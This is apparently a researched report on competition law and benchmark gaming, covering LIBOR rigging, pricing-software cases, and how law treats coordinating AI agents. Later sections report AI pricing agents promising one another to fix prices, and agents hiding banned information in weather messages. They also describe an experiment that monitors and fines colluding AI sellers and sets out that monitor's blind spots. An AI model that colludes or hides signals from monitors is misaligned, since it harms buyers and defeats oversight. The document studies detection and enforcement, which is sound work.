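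In the United States, a court would probably not apply the per se rule, because the sellers haven't agreed on prices and their rule might prevent deception. It might apply the per se rule if the group also refused to approve scores for value for money. The sellers could argue that their rule is ancillary to running a common score. This argument supports a ban on falsely claiming the group's score well, since the score would be worthless if anyone could claim a 92, but it supports a ban on the battery test poorly, since the test doesn't make the group's score less accurate.

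Whether a court would take only a quick look would then depend on whether buyers can verify the scores the rule withholds. Even Souter's majority treated bans on clearly verifiable claims differently, and AI sellers can make many claims easier to verify than a dentist's promise to be gentle. A seller could attach the laboratory's records to its listing, and a buyer's own agent could read all 200 results in seconds. If the court still wanted a full inquiry, the challenger could point to the sellers' 80% share and to the buyers who never learned about the batteries.

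The sellers could point to a real benefit. If each of them can advertise whatever measure flatters it, as the Rust agent did when it proposed a contest on performance, buyers may face five different scores with five different winners. But a less restrictive rule could address this by requiring any seller that advertises a score to publish its method and all its results, and to state that the score isn't the group's. The seller with 20 hand-picked laptops would have to disclose how it chose them, and the one with the laboratory test could advertise its result.

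In Europe, the Commission might well see the rule as a restriction by object, since it lets competitors stop one another from advertising real differences in quality, as the carmakers did. If the Commission looked at effects instead, the rule would be hard to defend under the guidelines, because members aren't free to use another measure. The sellers could still rely on Article 101(3), but they would have to show that a complete ban on unapproved scores was indispensable, which the milder rule makes very difficult.

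Both systems would therefore probably reject the rule as it stands. They differ more in who has to prove what.

| | US rule of reason | Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| That the rule harms competition | The challenger | The challenger, though it needn't prove effects if the rule is restrictive by object |
| That the rule has benefits | The sellers | The sellers |
| Whether a milder rule would do as well | The challenger | The sellers |

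Suppose the only unapproved scores were hard to check, such as a seller's rating of its own customer service, and nobody had any evidence about whether they misled buyers. The rule might survive in the United States, because the challenger couldn't show harm. It would fail in Europe if the Commission classed it as a restriction by object, because the sellers couldn't show a benefit. The European approach seems safer for buyers when the people who make a rule also hold the evidence about it. AI sellers that run their own score would hold nearly all of that evidence, including every request to advertise a score and the group's reason for each refusal.

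Those records would be more useful to an investigator than the text of the rule, as Breyer's list of rejected advertisements was. Suppose the group refused 40 scores in a year and the marketplace then checked them. If 35 were false, the rule is mostly doing what the sellers claim. If 35 were accurate, and most of those would have helped a seller overtake the one at the top, the sellers have been protecting the ranking from competition. The investigator would also want to know who voted on each request, since the top seller could benefit from blocking a rival's battery-life score.

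## Banks that misreported a benchmark they supplied

A careful buyer could notice the carmakers' agreed silence about recycling. It is harder to notice when competitors report false figures for a shared metric, as banks did for years with the London Inter-bank Offered Rate (LIBOR), a daily measure of what it cost large banks to borrow from one another.

Lenders used LIBOR to set the interest on other loans, so a company that borrowed at LIBOR plus 2% paid more whenever LIBOR rose. Traders used it in *interest rate swaps*, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate on a notional sum and the other pays a variable one. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on LIBOR, more than half of them swaps. Yet for many currencies and loan lengths, banks made very few loans of the kind LIBOR was supposed to measure.

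The banks' own trade association, the British Bankers' Association, ran the rate. The banks supplied the figures, traded on the result and helped oversee the process. The association didn't publish the names of its oversight committee's members or what the committee did about suspicious reports.

### How one report moves the average

Each working day, every bank on a panel reported the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m., and was supposed to do so without reference to the other banks' figures. For the major currencies, the panel had 16 banks. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest reports and averaged the remaining eight.

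Suppose the 16 honest reports run from 2.01% to 2.16% in steps of 0.01. The middle eight run from 2.05% to 2.12%, and their average is 2.085%. If the bank at 2.12% reports 2.00% instead, the calculation drops that report, but the bank at 2.04% moves up into the middle eight and the average falls to 2.075%. If the banks at 2.09%, 2.10%, 2.11% and 2.12% all report 2.00%, the average falls to 2.045%.

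| Banks that report falsely, from 2.12% down | Average if they report 2.00% | Average if they report 1.50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.085% | 2.085% |
| One | 2.075% | 2.075% |
| Four | 2.045% | 2.045% |
| Five | 2.035% | 1.973% |

In this example, one bank acting alone can lower the average by at most 0.01 percentage points, however low its report. Four banks can lower it by 0.04. If a fifth joins them, one of the false reports always falls in the middle eight, so how far they can lower the average depends only on how low they are willing to report.

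Trimming is less effective against modest lies. When the first bank reported 2.00%, a plain average of all 16 reports would have fallen by only 0.0075 points, less than the trimmed average did.

The UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) describes how, in November 2005, a supervisor of traders at Deutsche Bank asked the employee who made its dollar reports for a higher one-month rate, because the traders were due to receive interest at that rate on about $15 billion. The employee reported 4.295% instead of 4.29%. The other seven reports in the middle were all 4.29%, so the published rate rose to 4.29063%. The increase was worth about $7,800 in interest for the month. That is a small gain for a bank, but it came at the expense of whoever was on the other side of the trades, and the false report cost Deutsche Bank nothing.

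### Reporting low to look sound

The association published every bank's LIBOR report daily, so the reports also served as a score for each bank. During the financial crisis, a bank that admitted to paying more to borrow than its rivals did would seem to be in trouble.

The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2012), found that managers at the Swiss bank UBS told staff in August 2007 to "err on the low side". UBS's dollar reports immediately fell into the lowest quarter of the panel and stayed there while the bank announced losses and write-downs. According to the CFTC (2018), executives at Société Générale, including the chief financial officer, ordered similarly low reports from May 2010, during the Greek debt crisis, and staff warned that the bank's reports were "very far away from reality".

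Banks can misreport in this way without an agreement. If each of the 16 banks fears reporting the highest rate and lowers its report by 0.10 percentage points, the average drops from 2.085% to 1.985%. Trimming doesn't correct this, because no report is out of line with the rest. Borrowers then pay too little interest, lenders receive too little, and everyone loses a warning about the banks. The result is the same as when the five laptop sellers all hid the same share of their faulty returns, except that there is no pact for an antitrust authority to prosecute.

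### Reporting for the traders

Traders wanted the rate higher on some days and lower on others, depending on what they held. At UBS, the people who chose which rates to report were often derivatives traders themselves. At Société Générale, the treasury desk reported the rates and had positions of its own, so when other traders asked for a figure that would hurt the desk, it sometimes chose a compromise. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the Dutch bank Rabobank £105 million after finding that weak controls had encouraged collusion between traders and the staff who reported its rates.

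This was collusion in the everyday sense, but not between competitors. A bank that misreports only for its own traders may have committed fraud or broken financial rules without forming a cartel.

Traders could influence the benchmark more with help from other banks. In the CFTC's account, one senior yen trader at UBS enlisted traders at four or more rival banks and at least five brokers, the firms that arrange deals between banks. Over three years, the trader and colleagues made about 2,000 written requests for yen reports that suited them. The brokers sent other banks false suggestions for the day's rate, and one broker called the bank staff who followed these suggestions "sheep". The trader gave helpful brokers extra business and sometimes threatened to take business away, much as a cartel rewards and punishes its members.

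In December 2013 the European Commission fined eight institutions a total of €1.71 billion, according to its announcement, reproduced in Finextra's *Commission levies EUR1.7bn fines on banks for benchmark rigging*. The Commission found that one cartel, which ran from September 2005 to May 2008, involved EURIBOR, LIBOR's euro counterpart. Traders at Barclays, Deutsche Bank, RBS and Société Générale had discussed their banks' benchmark reports and their trading and pricing strategies. The Commission also found seven arrangements over yen rates, each between two banks and lasting from one to ten months. Barclays avoided a fine of about €690 million by revealing the euro cartel, and UBS avoided about €2.5 billion by revealing the yen arrangements.

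The total fell in 2016, when the Commission cut Société Générale's fine from €445.9 million to €227.7 million after the bank corrected its sales figures, according to Lexgo's *Commission reduced EURIBOR cartel fine imposed on Société Générale* (2016). Three banks that had refused to settle received separate fines. The General Court of the European Union's *Competition in the area of Euro Interest Rate Derivatives* (2023) reports fines of €337.2 million for JPMorgan Chase and €110 million for Crédit Agricole. A year later, the same court upheld a revised fine of €31.7 million for HSBC.

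Financial regulators and prosecutors imposed their own penalties for false reporting and manipulation:

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays | £59.5 million | $360 million |
| UBS | £160 million | $1.2 billion |
| Société Générale | None listed by the FCA | $750 million |

Altogether, the FCA puts British fines over LIBOR and EURIBOR at more than £757 million.

It can be hard to establish who was colluding with whom. *The EU General Court annuls in part the Commission's decision* (General Court of the European Union, 2017) explains that, in the broker Icap's appeal, the Commission hadn't proved Icap knew a second bank was involved in one of the yen cartels. Icap might have thought it was helping a single trader. An AI agent that passes on another agent's figures might also not know who else is involved, so an investigator would need to know what it had been told about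 the other agents.

### What the Supreme Court decided about Tom Hayes

Tom Hayes traded yen derivatives in Tokyo, first for UBS and then for Citigroup. In 2015 a London jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud, and he received a 14-year sentence, later cut to 11. Hayes admitted asking for reports that suited his trades. He argued that a bank could honestly give any figure within a range, and that he had only tried to influence which one it chose.

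The trial judge told the jury that a report couldn't be genuine if the person making it had considered trading advantage at all. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that this was wrong. The Court reasoned that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, so a report was false only if the person making it didn't believe it, and the jury should have decided whether they did. It also held that a bank didn't have to report the cheapest rate available to it. The Court quashed the convictions of Hayes and of Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader convicted over EURIBOR.

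The Court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, and that a jury might treat a trader's influence as a sign that a report was false. It didn't find that Hayes had been honest or decide that banks were free to report whatever suited their traders. The appeals concerned a fraud charge and did not affect the Commission's cartel decisions.

The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) explains that prosecutors decided against a retrial partly because both men had already served prison sentences. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned six more convictions, including that of Christian Bittar, who had pleaded guilty, leaving one of the original nine convictions in place. Since 2012, it has been a specific offence in Britain to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement to set a benchmark, but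 prosecutors still have to prove that the statement was false or misleading.

When a reported figure depends on opinion, whoever reports it has a lot of discretion. If a bank could honestly report anything from 2.10% to 2.13%, an employee who always picks the end that suits the traders will bias the benchmark, even if every figure is defensible. A laptop seller has the same discretion when it decides whether a cracked hinge was a defect or the buyer's fault. If it blames the buyer in every doubtful case, its score will be too high, although it might be able to defend each decision.

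### What statistical screens can and can't find

A *statistical screen* tests for patterns that honest reports would rarely produce. One kind compares each report with other evidence about the bank. UBS's low reports fit badly with its losses and credit downgrade, and in April 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* questioned the panel's low figures.

UBS's managers responded by telling staff to report "in the middle of the pack". Staff did so almost every day from June 2008 until at least mid-2009, even after UBS had lost $7.59 billion in a quarter and received more than $125 billion in government and central bank support. The CFTC found that some of these reports were also knowingly false. A check for outliers alone would have missed them because UBS was deliberately keeping its reports close to those of other banks.

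Another kind of screen looks for reports that cluster where they can move the average most. From September 2009 to March 2010, 88% of Société Générale's one-month dollar reports were among the three highest that counted, compared with about 19% (3 in 16) if positions in the panel were random. But positions aren't random, and a bank with fairly high borrowing costs might honestly rank near the same place for months. The CFTC could tell the difference because it also knew that the reports were above the bank's actual borrowing costs.

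In May 2010 the press and market analysts noticed Société Générale's high dollar reports and took them as a sign that it was struggling to borrow. Some of those reports may instead have been high because the bank was manipulating them. In response to the attention, its executives ordered falsely low reports.

Neither kind of screen would be likely to catch Deutsche Bank's extra 0.005 points, which is well within the range of honest disagreement.

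Screens also raise false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are false, and a screen catches 80% of the false ones but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It flags 40 false reports and 95 honest ones, so about 70% of its alarms are wrong. If half the reports were false, only about 11% of the alarms would be wrong. The share of wrong alarms therefore depends on how common false reports are, which the investigator is trying to find out.

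The LIBOR cases can't show how often a screen would flag honest banks, because regulators described only the banks they caught. A screen is probably best used to decide whose records to examine. The strongest evidence in these cases came from emails and chat messages, and from banks that confessed in return for immunity.

### An outside administrator and real transactions

The Wheatley Review recommended transferring LIBOR from the trade association to a new administrator under statutory regulation. Banks would have to support their reports with records of actual transactions, and the administrator would stop publishing rates for currencies and loan lengths that had too few transactions. It would also wait three months before publishing each bank's report, so that a bank would gain less from using its report to look sound. But the delay would also keep journalists and analysts from questioning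 a suspicious report until it was published.

The exchange company ICE took over running LIBOR in 2014. Wheatley had thought replacing LIBOR quickly was too risky, but regulators and banks later phased it out, and the last LIBOR rates ended in 2024, according to LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025). Most dollar contracts now use SOFR, a rate calculated from actual overnight loans secured by US government debt.

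A bank can still distort a rate based on transactions, but it has to pay to do so. Borrowing $1 billion for a month at 0.10 points above the market rate costs about $83,000, whereas a false report is free. The borrowing might still be worthwhile for a trader with $15 billion at stake, who would gain about $125,000 if the rate moved by 0.01 points. Using transactions therefore protects a rate well only when the market is so large that one bank's loans hardly move it. SOFR has such a market, but it measures something narrower than LIBOR did, because its lenders hold government bonds as security and have little reason to care whether the borrower is sound.

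Who supplies the transaction records also matters, because a rule that reporters must document their figures does little good if they can make up the documents. Société Générale prepared fictitious borrowing costs to justify its reports to LIBOR's administrator. Its internal audit in early 2012 concluded that the reports were consistent with the trade association's guidelines, despite what the CFTC called an abundance of evidence to the contrary.

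### How much agreement among reporters is worth

Suppose the laptop marketplace calculates its reliability score from the returns that the five sellers report. A buyer thinks the true fault rate is equally likely to be low or high, and each seller, reporting honestly and independently, would be right 80% of the time. If all five report a low rate, the odds that it is low are 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the sellers have agreed to report a low rate whatever the truth. The odds become

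(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 3.9,

or about 4 to 1. That is no better than a single honest report. With ten sellers, the odds are only about 2 to 1, because ten imperfect reporters who worked independently would seldom all agree.

The sellers could adopt stricter rules, such as keeping the agent that records returns separate from the one that sets prices. The CFTC ordered UBS to create a similar separation between its traders and the staff who made its reports. If the rules halved the chance of a pact to 5%, the odds would rise to about 7 to 1. One test by someone independent of the sellers, also right 80% of the time, would raise them to about 16 to 1. The rules would have to cut the chance of a pact to about 2% to do as well, and the sellers who enforced them would gain from breaking them.

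AI sellers may agree without colluding. Five agents that run the same model could classify doubtful returns the same way, just as every Gemini agent in Lee's pricing experiment opened at exactly the same price. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among five independent reporters.

The marketplace could get independent evidence by buying laptops anonymously. Suppose the sellers report that 4% of their laptops are faulty, but 12 of the 100 that the marketplace buys are faulty. If the true rate were 4%, a random sample of 100 would contain 12 or more faulty laptops less than once in a thousand tries. The marketplace would have to choose the laptops itself and hide its identity, because an agent that recognised a test order could send its best laptop.

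## Pricing software and what counts as an agreement

Investigators could prove what the LIBOR traders had arranged because the traders had written it down. Firms that use pricing software may leave no such record. Their prices can rise together without any contact between the firms, and section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids only agreements.

In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices, the Third Circuit appeals court explained that US courts find an agreement only if competitors had a "meeting of minds" or something close to it. Direct proof is rare, so customers who sue may rely on circumstantial evidence. Similar prices alone aren't enough, because each firm may have responded separately to the same market. The customers also need *plus factors*, such as a motive to conspire, or conduct that would make no sense for a firm that expected its rivals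 to compete.

### RealPage and the landlords' data

RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents to landlords every day, and landlords don't have to follow the recommendations (Fortune, 2025). But the US government's 2024 complaint, which Common Dreams quotes, alleged that competing landlords had agreed to give RealPage private information about their rents and lease terms. The recommendations one landlord received could therefore reflect what its competitors were actually charging.

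The Justice Department also alleged that the software had features designed to limit rent cuts and align competitors' rents, and that rival property managers shared sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said one landlord had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. That figure means little unless we know how much other rents rose in the same months. RealPage's lawyer says the company's use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

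Shared advice might matter even if landlords can ignore it. For example, suppose two landlords each own 100 apartments and rent out 95 of them at $2,000 a month.

| | Apartments let | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2,000 | 95 each | $190,000 each |
| Both charge $2,100 | 93 each | $195,300 each |
| One charges $2,100 | 87 | $182,700 |
| The other charges $2,000 | 100 | $200,000 |

Neither landlord would raise its rent alone, and each would gain by undercutting the other if both had raised it. Each needs some assurance that the other will charge $2,100. Software that recommends $2,100 to both and discourages cuts could provide that assurance.

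The settlement the Justice Department proposed on 24 November 2025 would stop RealPage from using competitors' private data to calculate rent recommendations. RealPage could still train its models on private data at least 12 months old, but the models could not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. A model could learn how quickly apartments usually rent in winter, but not that the building across the street has ten empty ones today. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and accept a monitor. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case* (2025) reports that the monitor would serve for three years.

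A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It includes no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). North Carolina's own case was still active after the approval (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). In October, a judge in Tennessee approved about $360 million in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). These settlements did not determine whether the landlords had an illegal agreement.

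Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called the federal settlement a sham because firms can also fix prices using public data. In the example, RealPage could still recommend $2,100 to both landlords after reading their advertisements. Removing the features that discouraged rent cuts probably does more to prevent this than limiting the data.

### Las Vegas and Atlantic City

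Two US appeals courts have considered hotels that used the same pricing software, made by a company called Cendyn, and they reached opposite results.

In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit decided *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, a case brought by guests of Las Vegas hotels. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another to follow Cendyn's advice, and argued instead that the hotels' separate licences had together raised prices. The court rejected this argument because a licence to receive advice didn't limit how a hotel could price its rooms or weaken its reasons to compete. It compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for a later check-out, but they would still have as much reason to compete for guests.

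The guests hadn't alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the court said its analysis might change if they had. It also left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outsider binding control over its prices. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026.

Three months later, the Third Circuit revived a similar lawsuit against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. Those guests did allege that Cendyn pooled the hotels' private prices and occupancy figures. They also alleged that the hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations, needed special permission to override one, and received a score from Cendyn for how often they did so. A cartel could use such a score to monitor its members, though the opinion contains no indication that the hotels saw one another's scores.

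In 2022, the Atlantic City hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Casino-hotels have an unusually strong reason to fill their rooms because guests also gamble, and the court could think of no explanation except collusion. But each hotel might have decided on its own to charge more because it had come to rely more on rooms. According to the court's footnotes, casinos' share of the hotels' revenue fell from about 72% to 55% between 2017 and 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. Higher room rates could also have caused that shift. The ruling only lets the case continue, so the guests still have to prove what they alleged.

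In Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas*, lawyers at Arnold & Porter consider the two rulings largely compatible, because the Atlantic City guests made allegations that the Las Vegas guests had not. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), sees a consensus emerging among US courts that a claim of an agreement among users of pricing software can survive an early challenge only if the users allegedly contributed private data that the software pooled to recommend prices.

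### Who answers for coordinated agents

AI agents can coordinate in at least four ways, and the law doesn't treat them alike.

| What the agents do | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out people's agreement to fix prices | Illegal per se | Illegal by object | Illegal |
| Follow a provider that pools private data | Illegal if the firms agreed to follow it, which a court may infer | Can be illegal as an exchange of information | Can be illegal as an exchange of information |
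| Promise one another in messages to fix prices | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | Probably illegal |
| React to one another's public prices | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, but the CMA may order remedies |

Software makes little legal difference when people have made the agreement. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes two online poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the agreement. Firms are liable for such an agreement, and the individuals responsible can be too.

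Cases with a common provider are harder to judge, because each firm may deal only with the provider. Lawyers call this *hub-and-spoke* coordination, with the provider as the hub and its customers as the spokes. US law treats it as price-fixing only if there is also a "rim", an agreement among the customers. The US antitrust agencies have argued for a broad view of what can form a rim. As Arnold & Porter (2025) describe that view, a provider's proposal to act together can be an invitation, which a firm can accept by signing up.

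EU and UK law also cover concerted practices, which fall short of an agreement. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system that had sent travel agencies a message about a cap on online discounts. The Court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting to the message or reporting it. The UK's CMA similarly warns that a firm may be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect a price recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody told the firm that it did. The software provider may also be liable.

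The European Commission has indicated that it is running several investigations into algorithmic pricing, according to Slaughter and May. In March 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, which is also under investigation, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*.

The law is least settled when the agents themselves make the promises, as Anthropic's pricing agents did. No people had a meeting of minds in that case, but an employer is liable for a salesperson who fixes prices without permission, and a court would probably treat an agent's promises similarly. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's control. The CMA (2026) told businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use breaks the law, though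 that guidance concerns consumer law. Criminal charges would be harder to bring in the United States, because prosecutors have to prove intent.

The promises may also be hard to find. The CMA describes an experiment in which agents, told not to share sensitive information directly, learned to hide it in a message about the weather. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, UK regulators have jointly considered whether existing powers could apply to agents that exchange price signals or coordinate bids.

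If the agents only watch and respond to one another's prices, as some did in the pricing experiments, there is usually nothing to prosecute. The UK is unusual in that the CMA may still be able to remedy the coordination after a market investigation, without establishing that the firms had any understanding. This could help future buyers even though nobody had broken the law.

### New laws in California and New York

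Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* notes that US states have begun to pass their own laws. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private. The law forbids using such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

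Five laptop sellers that ran the same AI model and gave it one another's prices might well be using such a method, but they wouldn't break the California law unless they had conspired or somebody had coerced them.

New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies only to residential rents. It covers software that collects information from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on those recommendations can break the law without ever having contacted another landlord, which avoids the problem of proving that landlords agreed with each other. RealPage sued to block the law before it took effect, arguing that it restricts speech. Neither state forbids separate programs from reacting to each other's public prices.

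### Whether the law reaches too little or too much

Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the FTC, has suggested imagining "a guy named Bob" in place of the algorithm. If Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing strategies from every firm in a market and then tell those firms what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. The Third Circuit found this persuasive. The comparison also supports the view that existing law is enough, since firms are already responsible for the people who act for them.

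But Bob may lawfully read the price tags in five shop windows and advise one of the shops, so the test does not cover agents that keep prices high by watching each other. It also may not cover every common provider. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, objected that *Gibson* exempts a whole category of agreements from the rule of reason, although experts agree that shared pricing software can raise prices.

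One practical reason courts have left tacit collusion alone is that they can't sensibly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices, which it has to watch to compete. With pricing software, a court could issue a narrower order that forbids programs from punishing price cuts. An investigator could test for this by forcing a cut in a copy of the market, as Tran and Yu did. But most of the untrained agents in their study didn't punish cuts, so the order would miss many agents that charge high prices for other reasons.

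Others fear that the law will restrict useful tools. The International Center for Law & Economics asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations would be conspiring if they used the same formulas in Excel. The court replied that a spreadsheet doesn't collect private data from competitors and return coordinated prices. Better forecasts can also make collusion harder. Miklós-Thal and Tucker, whom the court cites, found that a firm that can predict when customers will pay high prices is more tempted to undercut its rivals at those times.

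It seems reasonable to test for an agreement by whether a provider pools private data, because this leaves firms free to buy the same software. But the test can miss high prices that come from a shared model, such as those charged by Lee's Gemini sellers, which pooled no data.

A pending lawsuit concerns a different kind of restraint. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The case may test whether restraint that competitors defend as a safety measure counts as an agreement to limit output.

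### A service that detects gaming

Suppose the five laptop sellers set up a service to detect fake orders and hidden returns. Each seller sends it every order, because a fake buyer may be easier to spot across five sets of records than in one. This makes the service a hub that holds private data from every competitor. Listed prices are public, but the records also include secret discounts and how much each seller is selling. If the service shared this private data with the sellers, it could help them enforce a price floor while it protected the score.

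The simplest safeguard is to remove prices from order data before the seller shares it. The service can usually match payment accounts, delivery dates and returns without them. Prices sometimes help, for instance when a seller buys its own laptops for $1 each to collect ratings. In such cases, the seller's software could report only whether an order was far below the listed price, and the marketplace could check that report against a sample of payments.

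*Aggregation*, or publishing only combined figures, hides little about individual prices when there are only five sellers. Suppose the service reports that the average price buyers paid fell from $400 to $390. A seller that hasn't changed its own price knows that the other four have cut theirs by $50 in total. If the sellers punish undercutting with a general price war, they don't need to know who did it. With 100 sellers, a $50 cut by one of them would lower the average by only 50 cents.

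*Delay* makes a price floor harder to enforce. In the repeated game, if the other sellers learn of a secret discount only after *k* months, the undercutter gains 4 a month until then and loses 4 a month afterwards, so the floor holds only if dᵏ ≥ 0.5. This means d must be at least 0.5 with a one-month delay, as before, 0.79 with three months, and about 0.94 with the 12 months in the RealPage settlement. Sellers that expect to stay in business for years might be that patient, so delay isn't enough by itself. Delay would also be a poor rule for the evidence of gaming, since fake ratings can mislead buyers for as long as the service waits.

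The service should therefore send its findings about gaming to the marketplace quickly, but release prices late or not at all. Whoever runs it shouldn't also sell laptops or give pricing advice, and its data shouldn't train a model that sets prices. A seller's pricing agent shouldn't receive its reports. If agents have to send it messages, a form with a few fixed fields leaves less room for hidden signals than free text. The CMA's advice on pricing software would also be useful, particularly its suggestions to audit the input data, stress-test language models' prompts and explicitly instruct the models not to collude.

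The sellers could ask the Justice Department to review the plan first, as the fishing cooperatives did. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who discussed safety cooperation between AI companies opposed a special exemption, and several recommended reviews of this kind. The sellers would learn from a review which data they could probably share. But the review would be based on their own description of the service, and an update to the AI model behind the service could make that description wrong.

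## Colluding AI sellers under rules enforced from outside

The laptop sellers wouldn't need a service of their own if the marketplace wrote the rules, looked for breaches and imposed the penalties, and the agents only traded. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Institutional AI*, using AI sellers that tend to divide a market between them.

The experiment used Lin and colleagues' market, where each of two firms has one good that costs it $40 a unit to make and another that costs it $50. Each firm sees up to 30 rounds of past quantities, prices and profits, and keeps notes. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two, for six pairings in total. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three regimes.

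In the first regime, the prompt didn't mention any rules. In the second, it banned coordinating output, specialising in one product while leaving the other to a rival, and holding back production to raise prices. It warned that someone might be monitoring the firms, but firms that ignored the ban faced no penalty. In the third, a program monitored the market, fined firms, and reported each firm's status to both firms every round.

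### Warnings, fines and the way back

The program detects collusion with fixed thresholds rather than a language model. It checks for four patterns: the firms change their quantities together, their quantities stay unusually close for several rounds, one firm dominates a good, or a firm concentrates on one good. It then moves the firm between states, using only the moves listed in a rule file that it publishes before the run begins. It logs every move along with the evidence.

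| State | What happens to the firm | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Nothing | Evidence of collusion brings a warning |
| Warning | It receives a notice | The warning expires, or more evidence brings a fine |
| Fined | It loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200 | Improvement restores its standing, or persistent coordination brings suspension |
| Suspended | It can't produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

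A firm earns a credit after two rounds in which the market looks more competitive, and can use it to lower its fine by one level.

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, penalties should deter collusion when *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* is its size, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If the firms divide the two goods and each acts as a monopolist, each earns 1,800 a round, compared with about 1,444 under competition, so Δπ is about 356. A 35% fine would cost a firm 630, which is enough to deter collusion if the firm expects to pay it at least 56% of the time. For the 75% and 100% fines, the thresholds are 26% and 20%.

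The researchers scored each run from tier 0, no evidence of collusion, to tier 4, severe collusion.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier, with standard deviation | 3.10 ± 1.06 | 3.02 ± 1.05 | 1.82 ± 0.93 |
| Runs in tier 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Runs in tier 2 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Runs in tier 3 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

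The threat of a fine alone usually didn't stop the sellers from coordinating. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs under enforced rules, on average around the fifth round. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and rejected another 244 suspensions because the coordination hadn't lasted long enough.

The average tier fell in all six pairings. A test that treats each pairing as one observation gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest that six pairings can produce. This is good evidence about these three models in this market, but little evidence about other models.

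### What the scorer missed

The tiers depend on market concentration, as in Lin and colleagues' study, and on specialisation, the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their average. The researchers compare both measures with their values under competition, when each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. If a firm makes 50 and 24 instead, that small departure is enough to put the run in tier 2.

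Neither measure includes the price, which falls as the firms make more.

| Units each firm makes of its cheaper and dearer good | Price of each good | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 47 and 27 | 63.00 | 0 |
| 30 and 30 | 70.00 | 0 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.50 | 4 |

In the second row, the firms charge as much as a monopolist with the lower cost would, but score as well as competing firms. The program might still react, because it checks for quantities that stay close together. In the third row, the firms score as severe colluders, but buyers pay less than under competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues' agents often settled near the third row.

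Profits suggest that something similar happened here. Without rules, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829 a run, which competing firms would earn in fewer than 28 rounds. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as Lin and colleagues' did, the firms earned only about 55% of what they would have earned by competing. They were probably producing too much, which lowers prices. The results don't include what buyers paid, so the experiment shows that enforced rules can stop firms from dividing a market, but not that buyers gained.

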